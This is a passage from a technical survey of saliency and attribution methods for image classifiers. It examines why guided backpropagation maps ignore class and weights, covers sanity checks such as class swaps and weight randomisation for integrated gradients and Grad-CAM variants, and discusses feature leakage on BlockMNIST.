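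In these cases, GBP breaks the axioms that IG satisfies. Sundararajan and colleagues show that GBP violates the sensitivity axiom with the network ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)). At x1 = 3, the output falls from 2 to 0 as x2 rises from 0 to 2, but GBP gives x2 no credit because the signal passed back to x2's ReLU is never positive.

Small examples show that the other axioms fail as well:

- The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always zero, but GBP gives x a credit of 1 whenever x is positive. This violates the second part of sensitivity. It also violates implementation invariance, because a network with no hidden units could produce the same constant zero and give x nothing.
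- Subtracting GBP's lion map from its tiger map gives 2, 0 and −2, whereas GBP applied to the difference of the logits gives 3, 3 and 0. Linearity requires these to match.
- For inputs between 0 and 1, ReLU(a) + 1 − ReLU(1 − b) equals a + b, which treats the inputs alike. GBP gives a 1 and b 0, so it violates symmetry.
- The credits for the tiger logit sum to 4, but the logit rises by only 3 from a zero baseline, so completeness fails.

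Such small networks show what can go wrong, but they cannot show what GBP does when thousands of positive and negative signals mix.

### Why a random network returns the picture

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, studied that problem in an untrained network. The network passes an input image through one convolutional layer with a ReLU, then a fully connected layer that produces the logits. Every weight is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Because these weights contain no information about classes, any recognisable object in a map of this network must come from the method and the architecture.

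The convolutional layer applies N filters to each small patch of the image. If w_i is the i-th filter and y_j the j-th patch, both written as lists of numbers, the logit of class k is

f_k(x) = Σ_i Σ_j V_ijk × ReLU(w_i · y_j)

where V_ijk is the weight from filter i at patch j to class k. In the backward pass, V_ijk is the signal arriving at that filter's ReLU. GBP keeps it if both V_ijk and w_i · y_j are positive, then multiplies it by the filter w_i to get back to the pixels. Patch j therefore receives

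Σ_i ReLU(V_ijk) × w_i, summed over the filters with w_i · y_j > 0.

When N is large, this sum is close to N times the average value of a term. The signals V and the filters w are independent, so the average splits into two factors. One is the average of ReLU(V), a positive constant that is the same for every class. The class enters the formula only through V, so the approximated sum no longer depends on the class.

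The other factor is the average of the filters that respond to the patch. Random filters are equally likely to point in any direction, and those with w · y_j > 0 are the half on the same side as the patch. Averaging them cancels the components perpendicular to the patch and leaves the component along it, which is positive for every filter in that half. The average is therefore a constant times y_j / ‖y_j‖, a copy of the patch scaled to a fixed length. Placing these copies back in position gives approximately the input image, whichever class the user chose.

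Nie and colleagues get exactly the image by assuming that all patches have the same length and ignoring the borders. Patch lengths differ in a real photograph, and the formula makes faint patches as strong as bright ones. The result should look like the photograph with its local brightness evened out.

An example with two-pixel patches shows both the averaging and the loss of class information. Take eight filters of equal length, spread evenly around a circle, and a patch whose direction lies midway between two of them. Four filters respond, at 22.5° and 67.5° on either side of the patch. Suppose the tiger logit sends +1 to the filters at +22.5° and −67.5° and −1 to the other two, while the lion logit sends the opposite signals. The plain gradients for tiger and lion are then exact opposites, and both are at right angles to the patch. For each class, GBP keeps only the two filters that receive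 +1. Their sums lie 22.5° from the patch, on opposite sides for tiger and lion, so the cosine similarity between the maps rises from −1 to about 0.71. With a larger number of randomly drawn filters, both maps would move closer to the patch and to each other.

For the plain gradient, the same calculation uses the average of V instead of ReLU(V). That average is zero, so the plain gradient of a random network is unreadable random noise. This noise changes with the class, whereas the GBP map is readable but stays almost the same for every class.

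The deconvnet also yields noise in this network, but for a different reason. It drops the condition on w · y, so it averages over all the filters and their directions cancel. Max-pooling restores most of the missing condition, because the recorded positions mark the largest value in each pooling window, which usually comes from a filter that responded. This explains why Springenberg and colleagues got no recognisable structure from the deconvnet in a network without max-pooling. The recovery is never perfect, because pooling can pass over some active filters or select an inactive one. Nie and colleagues suggest that this imperfect recovery may cause the texture-like patterns in deconvnet maps.

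### Small filters and the number required

The average needs more filters when each filter has more weights. For p weights per filter and a permitted error of ε, roughly p/ε² filters are enough, ignoring less important factors. A filter covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours has 27 weights, so an error of 0.1 requires a few thousand filters at most. A fully connected unit that reads a whole colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 weights, and the same formula gives about 15 million units.

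Nie and colleagues checked this on a photograph of a tabby cat. GBP produced a recognisable cat in a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 by 7 pixels, but only noise in a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden units. They then shrank the picture to 64 by 64 pixels and enlarged the fully connected network to 70,000 hidden units, but its map was still worse than the one from a convolutional network with 64 filters.

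Sixty-four is far below the number the formula gives for filters of this size. The formula is an upper bound for a single patch, but each pixel in this network lies in about a dozen overlapping patches, so errors from different patches probably partly cancel. Recognising a cat also requires less accuracy than keeping the numerical error to 0.1.

The argument is much the same for deeper networks. In a deeper random network, the signal that reaches the first convolutional layer has passed through the layers above, so it is no longer a single weight. Nie and colleagues show that these signals are still approximately independent Gaussian draws with mean zero, so the averaging in the first layer works as before. In a VGG-16 with random weights, GBP reproduced the fine detail of the picture.

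### What training changes

Trained filters are not random, so the theorem does not cover them. Nie and colleagues extend it with two less formal arguments.

Trained filters point in only some of the possible directions. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, for example, and a smooth patch may activate none of them. Nie and colleagues call the regions of patch space that no filter covers "dead zones". Patches in a dead zone drop out of the map, and higher layers remove more patches in the same way, so GBP recovers only part of the image. Its pictures resembled those from a simple vertical edge detector but left out some of the background.

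Nie and colleagues also explain why the class fades. They compared two units in the first of the fully connected layers at the end of VGG-16 and found that the histograms of their incoming weights were almost identical narrow bell curves. They conclude that the backward pass from any unit in this layer produces almost the same picture. Because GBP filters out negative signals, a class logit can only combine these pictures with non-negative weights, so the result is almost the same picture whichever class is chosen.

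This step is weaker than the theorem. Two units can have identical weight histograms but have their large weights on different features. The conclusion requires these differences to average out over the many connections, as they do in the random network, and only experiments can show whether they do. In experiments by Nie and colleagues, changing the class or leaving the fully connected layers random hardly altered the trained network's maps. Sarpong and Commey therefore list GBP's insensitivity to the weights of standard classifiers as an empirical finding rather than a theorem.

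Nie and colleagues go further and write that GBP maps are "in principle" unrelated to the network's decisions, but their own account of trained networks doesn't quite support this. Which patches survive depends on the trained convolutional filters, and so does the decision. A better-supported reading is that the map shows which parts of the picture activated the convolutional layers, largely regardless of which class they supported. Such a map would show fur as well as stripes, and also grass if the filters responded to its texture.

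### Convergence to a single direction

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found the same loss of class information in a wider family of methods that alter backpropagation. Their theorem concerns the z⁺ rule, which several of these methods use. At each layer, the rule divides a unit's credit among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones. This means that each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries.

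A long product of such matrices tends towards a rank-1 matrix, in which every column is a multiple of one vector c. Multiplying a rank-1 matrix by any signal from the top gives a multiple of c, so the signal can change the size or sign of the result but not its pattern. Software usually rescales a map before displaying it, so a tiger signal and a lion signal would produce the same picture.

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) shows how fast this can happen. Its two columns have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Multiplying two copies of the matrix raises the similarity to 0.976, three copies to 0.997 and four to 0.9997. Each multiplication replaces the columns with positive mixtures of the old ones, which always lie between the old columns. Sixt and colleagues picture a cone that contains all the columns and narrows with every layer.

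Negative entries can prevent the narrowing. If a matrix has rows (2, −1) and (1, 2), its columns are at right angles and stay that way however many copies of the matrix we multiply. But a few negative entries don't guarantee this. Layer-wise relevance propagation is a method that often uses the z⁺ rule. One variant of it gives positive contributions twice the weight of negative ones, and it still converged in the experiments.

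The theorem requires that the matrices themselves converge to a limit with no zero column and no two columns at right angles. It describes infinitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues simulated a chain with matrix sizes like those of VGG-16. The product of random non-negative matrices converged to a single direction, to within floating-point precision, after about seven multiplications. In real networks, small convolutional filters slow convergence because they mix information only between nearby locations.

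The theorem doesn't cover GBP. GBP removes negative signals but leaves the negative weights in place. Its backward pass also isn't linear, so no fixed matrix describes it. Sixt and colleagues call this a different failure and refer to the analysis by Nie and colleagues, but they include GBP in their measurements.

To measure convergence, they replaced the signal at a chosen layer with a random vector and passed it back through the lower layers using each method's own rule. They repeated this with a second random vector and computed the cosine similarity of the two signals at every lower layer. A value near 1 means that the signal's direction at that layer hardly depends on the starting vector. They used 200 ImageNet validation images, with five random vectors for each image.

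Almost every altered method, including GBP and the deconvnet, reached a similarity of at least 0.99 on VGG-16 and on ResNet-50, a 50-layer network with connections that skip over layers. The exceptions were DeepLIFT and a form of layer-wise relevance propagation that, in networks like these, equals the plain gradient multiplied by the input. One variant that weights negative contributions heavily also converged less strongly on VGG-16. The methods that converged gave almost identical maps for the correct class and a random one.

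In the convolutional layers, Sixt and colleagues computed the similarity separately at each location. A value of 0.99 therefore means that the signals have nearly the same mix of features at a location, but one signal could still be stronger than the other on the left of the picture and weaker on the right. They observed this in a hybrid method that treats the fully connected layers of VGG-16 differently from the convolutional ones. Changing the later layers made whole regions of its map brighter or darker but left the details within each region the same. GBP can therefore have a high similarity score and still depend somewhat on the class at a coarse scale.

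The measurements also count against PatternNet and PatternAttribution, which Kindermans and colleagues proposed as remedies for suppressors, because both methods converged. They compute each pattern by multiplying a unit's weights by the covariance of its inputs, which pulls all the patterns towards the direction in which the data vary most. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge that some convergence may be desirable for PatternNet, because its purpose is to recover the signal in the data. But a method that recovers the same signal for every class doesn't explain why the network predicted one class rather than another.

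### Why true gradients and IG escape

The plain gradient multiplies by all the network's weights, including the negative ones, and passes negative signals on. Evidence for a class can therefore cancel evidence against it during the backward pass, as it did for fur, and different classes can produce different patterns at the pixels. IG averages plain gradients along its path without filtering them by sign, so Sixt and colleagues count it among the methods that do not converge. They infer this from how IG works; the cosine measurements were for altered forms of backpropagation.

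A modified version of DeepLIFT gives more direct evidence that mixing signs matters. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative contributions separately but lets each influence the other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed only this interaction, the method converged, as their theory predicted.

IG's maps for different classes don't converge, but they aren't wholly independent, because each pixel's credit includes the same factor, the difference between image and baseline, whatever the class. In the small network, IG's tiger map is 2, 1 and 0 and its lion map is −1, 1 and 0. Their cosine similarity is about −0.32, compared with −0.5 for the plain gradients. Taking absolute values, as many displays do, would raise the similarity to about 0.95, and a viewer could then mistake two maps that give the stripes opposite signs for nearly the same map.

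Sixt and colleagues also suggest why users took so long to notice the problem in GBP and related methods. Most pictures in the standard test sets show a single class of object, so a map that outlines the object looks right whatever class the user selects. It is also easy to blame the network for a strange map. They add that methods like GBP mostly highlight contours, although ImageNet classifiers rely heavily on texture and may label a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant.

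### Alignment with the input

Neither Nie and colleagues' explanation of GBP nor the rank-1 theorem for the z⁺ rule accounts for both methods, yet the two methods produce similar maps. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, take this similarity as a sign of a common cause. They define alignment as the cosine similarity between a map and the image, and argue that all these methods increase it by filtering out negative terms.

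Their reasoning starts from the activations and signals at one layer. The plain gradient sends a signal down to each activation below the layer. Multiplying each of these activations by its signal and adding the products gives a total. If we ignore the constants that each layer adds, this total equals the sum, over the layer's units, of each unit's activation times the signal arriving at it. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so a unit lowers the total only if its signal is negative. GBP removes these negative terms, which raises the total.

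In the small network, the input is 1 for stripes, 1 for fur and 0 for mane, so h1 is 2 and h2 is 1. With the plain gradient, the total for the tiger logit is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3. GBP removes the negative term, which raises the total to 4. The alignment for the tiger logit rises from 0.87 to exactly 1, because the GBP map of 2, 2 and 0 is the input doubled. The alignment for the lion logit rises from 0 to 0.5.

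Zheng and colleagues prove that in a random network with one hidden layer and enough filters, any rule of this kind approximately returns the input. They assume that the weights favour no direction, which is a weaker condition than the Gaussian weights Nie and colleagues assumed, so the earlier theorem becomes a special case. They argue that in deeper networks the alignment passes from layer to layer, using only the weights of active units. Randomising the weights leaves this process intact, which would explain why the maps survive.

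The cosine measurements show that different signals end up pointing the same way, but not which way. According to the theory of Zheng and colleagues, they point in the direction of the input. Zheng and colleagues contrast this theory with an explanation by Binder and colleagues, who attribute the stability of the maps to large activations that keep contributing strongly after randomisation.

To compare the theories, Zheng and colleagues ran experiments on VGG-16. They varied the distribution of the random weights, compared removing weights with randomising them, and compared the roles of large and small activations. They report that their predictions fitted the results better than the earlier accounts' predictions did. Because the tests centre on one network, they are stronger evidence for the mechanism than for its generality.

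Researchers disagree most sharply about what a GBP map means. Nie and colleagues regard it as a partial copy of the image, unrelated to the decision. Zheng and colleagues regard it as the input information that the network used to decide, and say people are wrong to read it as a set of importance scores. In their view, a GBP map is broad by design and should include shared features.

The word "used" overstates what the map shows. Under the same theorem, guided backpropagation through a random network recovers the whole picture, even though that network has learned no classes. Active units show what information reached a layer, but that information may have no effect on later layers or may lower the class score. In the tiger example, fur gets full credit because it activates h1, and the map does not show its opposite effect through h2.

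Zheng and colleagues leave constants out of the theory because these methods don't use them in the backward pass, but the constants still determine which units are active. In f = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b), the constant 1 inside the ReLU keeps the inhibitor on at a = b = 0.3. The plain gradient there is (1, 1), which is perfectly aligned with the input, but GBP replaces it with zeros. Filtering destroys the alignment instead of increasing it, so the theory can't guarantee that GBP will show all the information a trained network used.

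## Changing the class or the weights and comparing maps

Theory does not settle whether a trained network's guided backpropagation (GBP) map depends on the chosen class. The signals that separate "tiger" from "lion" might average out before they reach the pixels, as they do in a random network, or enough of them might survive to change the map. Researchers can check by comparing the maps for two classes on the same photograph. They can also keep the photograph and class the same, replace the trained weights with random numbers, and compare the maps before and after.

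### Changing the class

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) reported an early test of this kind in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. They point out that a backward pass depends on the signal at the top, which selects the unit to explain, and on a record of which ReLUs were active in the forward pass and which position held the maximum in each max-pooling window. They ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet, an early image classifier, and kept this record fixed while changing the signal at the top. They tried the most active unit, another unit chosen at random, and a random positive mixture of all the units.

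The resulting pictures barely differed, particularly when the signal started in the deepest layers. This held for the deconvnet, for a hybrid method with the same ReLU rule as GBP, and even for the plain gradient, which lets negative signals through. From the deepest layers, the deconvnet responded almost uniformly and did not single out the foreground. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that the plain gradient and the hybrid pick out whatever foreground object the network responded to, but that choosing a class does not determine which object that is.

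They then gave the maps to GrabCut, a program that separates an object from its background, and compared the results with hand-drawn outlines for 4,276 photographs. On AlexNet, the predicted and true outlines overlapped by 57.1% for the plain gradient and 55.6% for the GBP-like hybrid, compared with 46.3% when GrabCut started from a fixed blob in the middle of the picture. The photographs covered 445 categories, and the network had labels for only 215 of them. The maps could therefore help to outline objects for which the network had no class, though GrabCut clearly accounted for much of the overlap.

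Nie and colleagues repeated the class swap on VGG-16 with their photograph of a tabby cat. For each method, they made one map for the highest logit and two more for logits picked at random, 482 and 560. The three GBP maps were almost the same, as were the three deconvnet maps, but the plain gradient maps differed greatly. The team also chose two random classes for each of 10,000 ImageNet images and measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for GBP.

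The two groups agree about GBP but disagree about the plain gradient. Nie and colleagues cite the 2016 work as finding the plain gradient sensitive to the class, but it reports the opposite. Both observations could be right. Mahendran and Vedaldi judged a few pictures by eye, and a viewer mostly notices where a fuzzy cloud of bright pixels lies. The distance used in the later experiment adds up differences at every pixel, so it also reflects changes of sign inside the cloud.

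A large distance doesn't prove that a map contains useful class information either. The plain gradient's distance was also far larger than GBP's in a VGG-16 with random weights, which had learned nothing about any class.

Nie and colleagues also changed a photograph of a panda, too slightly to notice, so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient for the predicted class changed significantly, but the GBP map hardly changed. This fits the view that GBP copies parts of the picture, since the picture was nearly the same. The result is weaker evidence that the plain gradient tracks the class, because small changes to an image can disturb the plain gradient even when the prediction stays similar. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) measured the largest change that slight noise produced in each method's maps, which was 0.168 for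 the plain gradient, 0.116 for integrated gradients (IG) and 0.041 for GBP.

### Numbers for the most and least likely class

Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *There and Back Again*, turned the class swap into a standard measure by computing the rank correlation between two maps of each image, one for the class the network ranked most likely and one for the class it ranked least likely. The least likely class is almost never in the picture, so its map should be uninformative and the correlation should be near zero. On 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, GBP scored close to 1 at every layer of VGG-16 they examined. Several methods that add up positive and negative contributions scored below zero, which Rebuffi and colleagues attribute to the network having learned that evidence for one class counts against the other.

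They did not report a score for IG, but Li and colleagues did, using Pearson correlation instead of rank correlation. The figures below are averages over two photograph datasets, COCO and PASCAL VOC, and two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in the output. RISE does something similar with many random masks.

| Method | Correlation between the two maps |
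|---|---|
| GBP | 0.99 |
| IG | 0.516 |
| Plain gradient | 0.461 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 |
| Occlusion | −0.099 |
| RISE | −0.239 |

In one of their examples, GBP produced almost the same map for the most likely class, "cat", as for the least likely, "bed". That map cannot be specific to either class unless the network recognised cats and beds by the same evidence. Together with the VGG-16 results, this is strong evidence against the claim that GBP favours class-specific features.

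IG's correlation of 0.516 is harder to interpret. The two maps share about a quarter of their variance, so IG responds to the class but also retains a good deal that does not depend on it. Most of the similarity probably does not come from the factor x_i − x′_i, which is the same for every class, because the plain gradient lacks that factor and scores nearly as high. The similarity may arise because the signals for both classes pass through the same active ReLUs. It may also come from a component that all the logits share, which would appear in every logit map without affecting any prediction.

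An accurate method can produce similar maps for different classes. If a classifier has separate labels for "tiger" and "Bengal tiger", and the second logit is always half the first, then by linearity IG gives each pixel half as much credit on the second map as on the first. The correlation is exactly 1, and both maps are accurate. In the small tiger and lion network, the two probabilities add up to 1, so their signed IG maps are exact opposites. The stripes get 0.453 for the tiger probability and −0.453 for the lion probability, and fur gets nothing in either case. The absolute values are identical, as they should be, because both classes depend on the same stripes.

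### The CASE study

In *CASE*, Williamson and colleagues compared the maps for the classes that the network ranked first and second. This is a harder test than comparing the most and least likely classes, which rarely have much in common. They kept the top 5% of pixels in each map and calculated what share of these pixels the two maps had in common. They used four networks (ResNet-50, VGG-19, DenseNet-201 and ConvNeXt-Large) and two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, which consists of tiny pictures in 100 classes. For each combination of network and dataset, they drew 1,000 validation images and kept those that the network classified correctly.

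Williamson and colleagues then applied a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the images by how far their overlap lies from a chosen value, here 50%, and checks whether the larger differences fall mostly on one side. The null hypothesis was that the median overlap is at least 50%, and a method passed if the test rejected this with p below 0.05.

The five existing methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM, Ablation-CAM and LayerCAM. All of them weight the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, and neither IG nor GBP was among them. The p-values for ImageNet, including those for the authors' own method, CASE, were:

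| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

The existing methods passed in 10 of the 20 combinations, five of them on DenseNet. Williamson and colleagues traced DenseNet's advantage to the layer they had used. In its last convolutional layer, fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class, compared with several hundred in the other networks. When they switched to the normalisation layer just before the classifier, where nearly all the channels are active, only Score-CAM and CASE still passed. For CIFAR-100 they report only DenseNet, which they retrained from five random starting points,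 and all the methods passed each time.

A threshold of 50% is lenient. Two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by about 5%, so a method could pass with an overlap of 45%, nine times the chance level. On the other hand, these maps are coarse. Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 begins with a 7 by 7 grid, and 5% of that is about two and a half cells. If both classes peak in the same cell, the overlap will be high even when the evidence within the cell is different. The top two classes are also often similar, such as two breeds of terrier, and may depend on many of the same features.

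To make the maps more specific, CASE removes what a class has in common with its rivals. It looks up the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target and averages their gradients at the chosen layer. If γ is the target's gradient and γ̄ this average, CASE replaces γ with

γ⊥ = γ − (⟨γ, γ̄⟩ / ‖γ̄‖²) × γ̄

which is the part of γ at right angles to γ̄. It then weights the feature maps by γ⊥ and keeps the positive values. If the target's gradient and the average were parallel, nothing would remain, but this did not happen in any of the 4,774 maps that the researchers checked. Using one, five or ten rival classes instead of three made little difference.

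The formula for γ⊥ has a possible weakness. In the small network, the tiger gradient at the hidden units h1 and h2 is (2, −1) and the lion gradient is (−1, 2). Their inner product is −4 and the lion gradient's squared length is 5, so γ⊥ is (2, −1) + 0.8 × (−1, 2) = (1.2, 0.6). This gives positive weight to h2, which responds to fur and mane and lowers the tiger logit. The formula removes the common direction when the two gradients roughly agree, but it removes part of the contrast when they oppose each other. Adding 2h1 + 2h2 to both logits changes no probability, yet it changes γ⊥ to about (3.5, −0.9). The overlap test does not measure how often large networks produce opposing gradients, so that would need to be tested separately.

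Williamson and colleagues also masked the top 5% of pixels and measured the fall in the network's confidence. CASE did about as well as the other methods on DenseNet and ResNet, but on VGG its average fall was 0.132, against 0.154 for LayerCAM and 0.147 for Score-CAM. They explain that the features that best separate two classes are not always the ones that most affect the confidence. Their study shows that class-insensitive maps are common in the Grad-CAM family, but it provides no evidence about IG or GBP, because fine-grained gradients and coarse feature maps can fail for different reasons.

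### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) kept the class fixed and changed the network's weights. They replaced the weights in the top layer of a trained network with random numbers and made a new map. They then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. In a second version, they randomised a single layer and left the rest as trained. A map that stays the same throughout cannot help anyone find a fault in what the network learned.

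The main network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet. The experiments also used small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Maps were compared by rank correlation, computed once with signed credits and once with absolute values, and by two measures of visual structure. One of these, SSIM, compares local patterns of brightness, and the other compares the directions of edges.

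The plain gradient changed, so it passed. Adebayo and colleagues report that GBP showed no change on any network or dataset, no matter how many layers they randomised. Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from GBP, failed in the same way.

For IG, the signed rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the absolute values remained correlated with those of the original, and the maps stayed similar on both measures of structure. In the map for a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, the bird's shape was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. Adebayo and colleagues warn that someone inspecting such maps by eye could fail to notice that the network had changed.

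Randomising the weights in the fully connected layers of VGG-16 hardly altered GBP's maps, but Nie and colleagues found that randomising some of the convolutional layers did change them. When they randomised only the first convolutional layer, the map became blurry. Randomising a layer in the middle brought back much of the background, and randomising one near the end of the convolutional part left the map clean. The map therefore depends on the early filters, which determine what parts of the picture get through, and hardly at all on the layers that turn features into class scores.

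### Why outlines survive in integrated gradients

The bird's outline remains in the IG map after the weights are randomised because IG multiplies each averaged gradient by x_i − x′_i, which does not depend on the weights. In a linear model with random weights w, the credit is w_i(x_i − x′_i), a noisy copy of the image. Suppose the bird's pixels have a value of 0.9, the background pixels have a value of 0.1 and the baseline is black. Whatever random weights we draw, the bird's credits are on average nine times as large in magnitude as the background's, so the outline appears as a boundary between strong and weak noise.

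The signs come entirely from the weights, so the signed correlation disappears. For example, a picture like a handwritten digit might have a fifth of its pixels white and the rest black. If we multiply it by two independent sets of weights drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, the correlation between the two resulting maps is 0 on average when we keep the signs. With absolute values, it is about 0.58, because every black pixel gets exactly zero credit in both maps. Adebayo and colleagues ran a similar experiment with pairs of random vectors and found that the structure of the input dominated the product, especially for inputs that are mostly zero.

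Convolution adds edges to the map even without the multiplication. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that slides a single 3 by 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU and sums the results. Each pixel lies under nine positions of the filter, and its gradient is the sum of the weights for the positions where the ReLU was active. In a uniform area all nine ReLUs are in the same state, so neighbouring pixels get the same gradient. Near an edge only some are active, so the gradient changes. For the same reason, an edge detector, which involves no classifier, can produce a picture much like an attribution map.

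The outline can survive even when IG is working correctly. A network with random weights still computes some function of the image, and the bright pixels account for much of the difference between its outputs for the image and for an all-black one. IG's credits add up to that difference, just as they do in a trained network. A bird-shaped map therefore doesn't show that the network recognised a bird. The magnitude of an IG credit partly measures the pixel's brightness relative to the baseline, which has no fixed relation to the class. The sign carries more information about what the network learned.

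### Training on random labels

In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. Such a network has to memorise the labels, and it does no better than guessing on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using MNIST and Fashion MNIST.

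The plain gradient changed substantially. The IG maps also changed, mainly in their signs, but the digit's shape was still easy to see. This time GBP changed visibly too, though it still gave positive credit to most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues argue that an analyst could take such maps as evidence that the classifier is sound.

That is a fair warning about how people read the maps, but it doesn't show that the maps are wrong. Nearly all the variation between MNIST images is in the strokes of the digits, so a network that memorised random labels must have used those strokes, as a network trained on true labels does. A map of what either network used should therefore highlight the digit. The networks should differ in how they used the strokes, but a map with one number per pixel can show little of that beyond the sign.

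### The dispute over randomisation tests

The same difficulty affects the weight test on ordinary photographs. If a picture contains one prominent object, both a trained network and a random one may respond mainly to that object, so similar maps prove little. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Yona and Greenfeld show that the outcome of the test depends on the data. They built images containing two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. They then compared both with a random network of the same design. A good map should highlight a different part of the same image for each network.

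The plain gradient and GBP both passed on these images. Their maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from the maps of the random network. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that this kind of test gives no reason to prefer either method.

Their result shows that training does affect GBP maps, which agrees with the result from the partly randomised VGG-16. Filters that respond to digits are of little use to a network trained only to name shapes, so the digit can disappear from its GBP map. But the test compares networks trained for different tasks, not two classes within one network, where the same filters serve every class. GBP can produce different maps for a shape classifier and a digit classifier and still produce the same map for "circle" and "square". The result therefore does not contradict the class-swap results, which bear more directly on class-specific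 features.

Binder and colleagues explain that large activations keep contributing strongly after randomisation, which raises a different objection. Randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers unchanged for most of the test. If the object in the picture produced the large activations in those layers, it still affects the partly randomised network's output, and an accurate map should continue to show it. On this view, the test penalises accurate maps. Under the alignment theory of Zheng and colleagues, a map can also remain stable while reflecting something real about the network. Neither account shows that GBP's map is specific to a class.

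Whether a method passes can also depend on the similarity measure and on how the map is displayed, so a "pass" or "fail" means little unless both are stated. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM among the methods that pass, but when they compared maps by SSIM on Inception v3, it stayed near the top of the similarity scale with GBP and Guided Grad-CAM. IG's result depends on whether the map keeps the signs of the attributions.

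Researchers still use the test, and some conclude more from it than it supports. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the top-down version to HiT, an image classifier built to explain its own decisions. HiT's maps changed a great deal as the weights were randomized, and the paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The change shows that the maps depend on the weights. But the output of a program that ignored the picture and turned the weights into a pattern of dots would also change completely, and so would a correct map with its pixels shuffled in an order that depended on the weights. Changing the class has the same limit. IG gives different maps for "tiger" and "lion", but that difference doesn't show whether it gave the stripes, the fur and the grass their proper shares of the credit.

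## Images where the right answer is known

Researchers can test how a map assigns credit by building images and choosing where to put the evidence for the class. They then know where the useful information is, but not fully how a trained network treats the rest of the image. Several results for IG and GBP depend on that difference.

### A digit and a decoy

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built a dataset called BlockMNIST, partly to check the results of DiffROAR, their pixel-removal test. Each image stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains a square with lines across it and carries no information about the class. Either block is equally likely to be on top. The design imitates photographs, in which objects appear in different places and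 share simple patterns, such as edges, with their backgrounds.

Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a simpler network without convolutions. Both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly. Setting every pixel of the null block to zero changed almost none of their predictions, so the researchers concluded that the networks relied only on the digit. Yet the plain gradients highlighted both blocks. The same happened with other pairs of digits and with all ten digits.

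In a control dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, the digit was always in the top block. The gradients of networks trained on these images highlighted the digit and very little of the square. Since the square was still there, its edges alone can't explain the earlier result. The difference was that no training image had a digit at the bottom. Shah and colleagues call the earlier effect feature leakage, meaning that the gradient highlights places where class evidence appears in other images but not in the one being explained. When they moved the digit to the bottom, these networks' accuracy fell to about 55%, so they had learned to detect digits only at the top.

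Adversarial training also stopped the leakage. It alters each image slightly, in the way that most increases the network's error, and trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. The resulting networks were just as accurate on BlockMNIST, but their gradients highlighted only the digit.

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with IG, GBP, layer-wise relevance propagation, occlusion, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. For networks with ordinary training, all five methods highlighted the null block as well as the digit. IG and GBP highlighted only the digit on BlockMNIST-Top and on BlockMNIST after adversarial training. The appendix shows example maps rather than scores, so it doesn't establish whether IG leaked less than GBP.

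The occlusion result raises doubt about the assumption that the networks ignored the square, because occlusion can highlight the square only if covering part of it changes the output. The blanking check measured the predicted label, which can stay the same while the logit changes. The networks may therefore have responded to the square a little, and some of the credit on it may be correct. Either way, IG and GBP credited a region that carried no information about the class, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they favour class-specific features.

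### Feature leakage in ten numbers

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. Each image is a row of d blocks, all containing noise of size at most η. Only one block, chosen at random from the first half of the row, also contains a fixed pattern, multiplied by +1 for one class and −1 for the other.

The theorem applies to a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and unlimited width. Earlier work had shown that if training such a network converges, it reaches a max-margin classifier, which makes the lowest score for a correct answer as high as possible for weights of a fixed total size. Shah and colleagues prove that if η is below 1/(10d), there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient has the same non-zero magnitude on every block in the first half of the image and is zero on every block in the second half. The gradient therefore highlights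 every block that could contain evidence, but doesn't show where the evidence is in a particular image.

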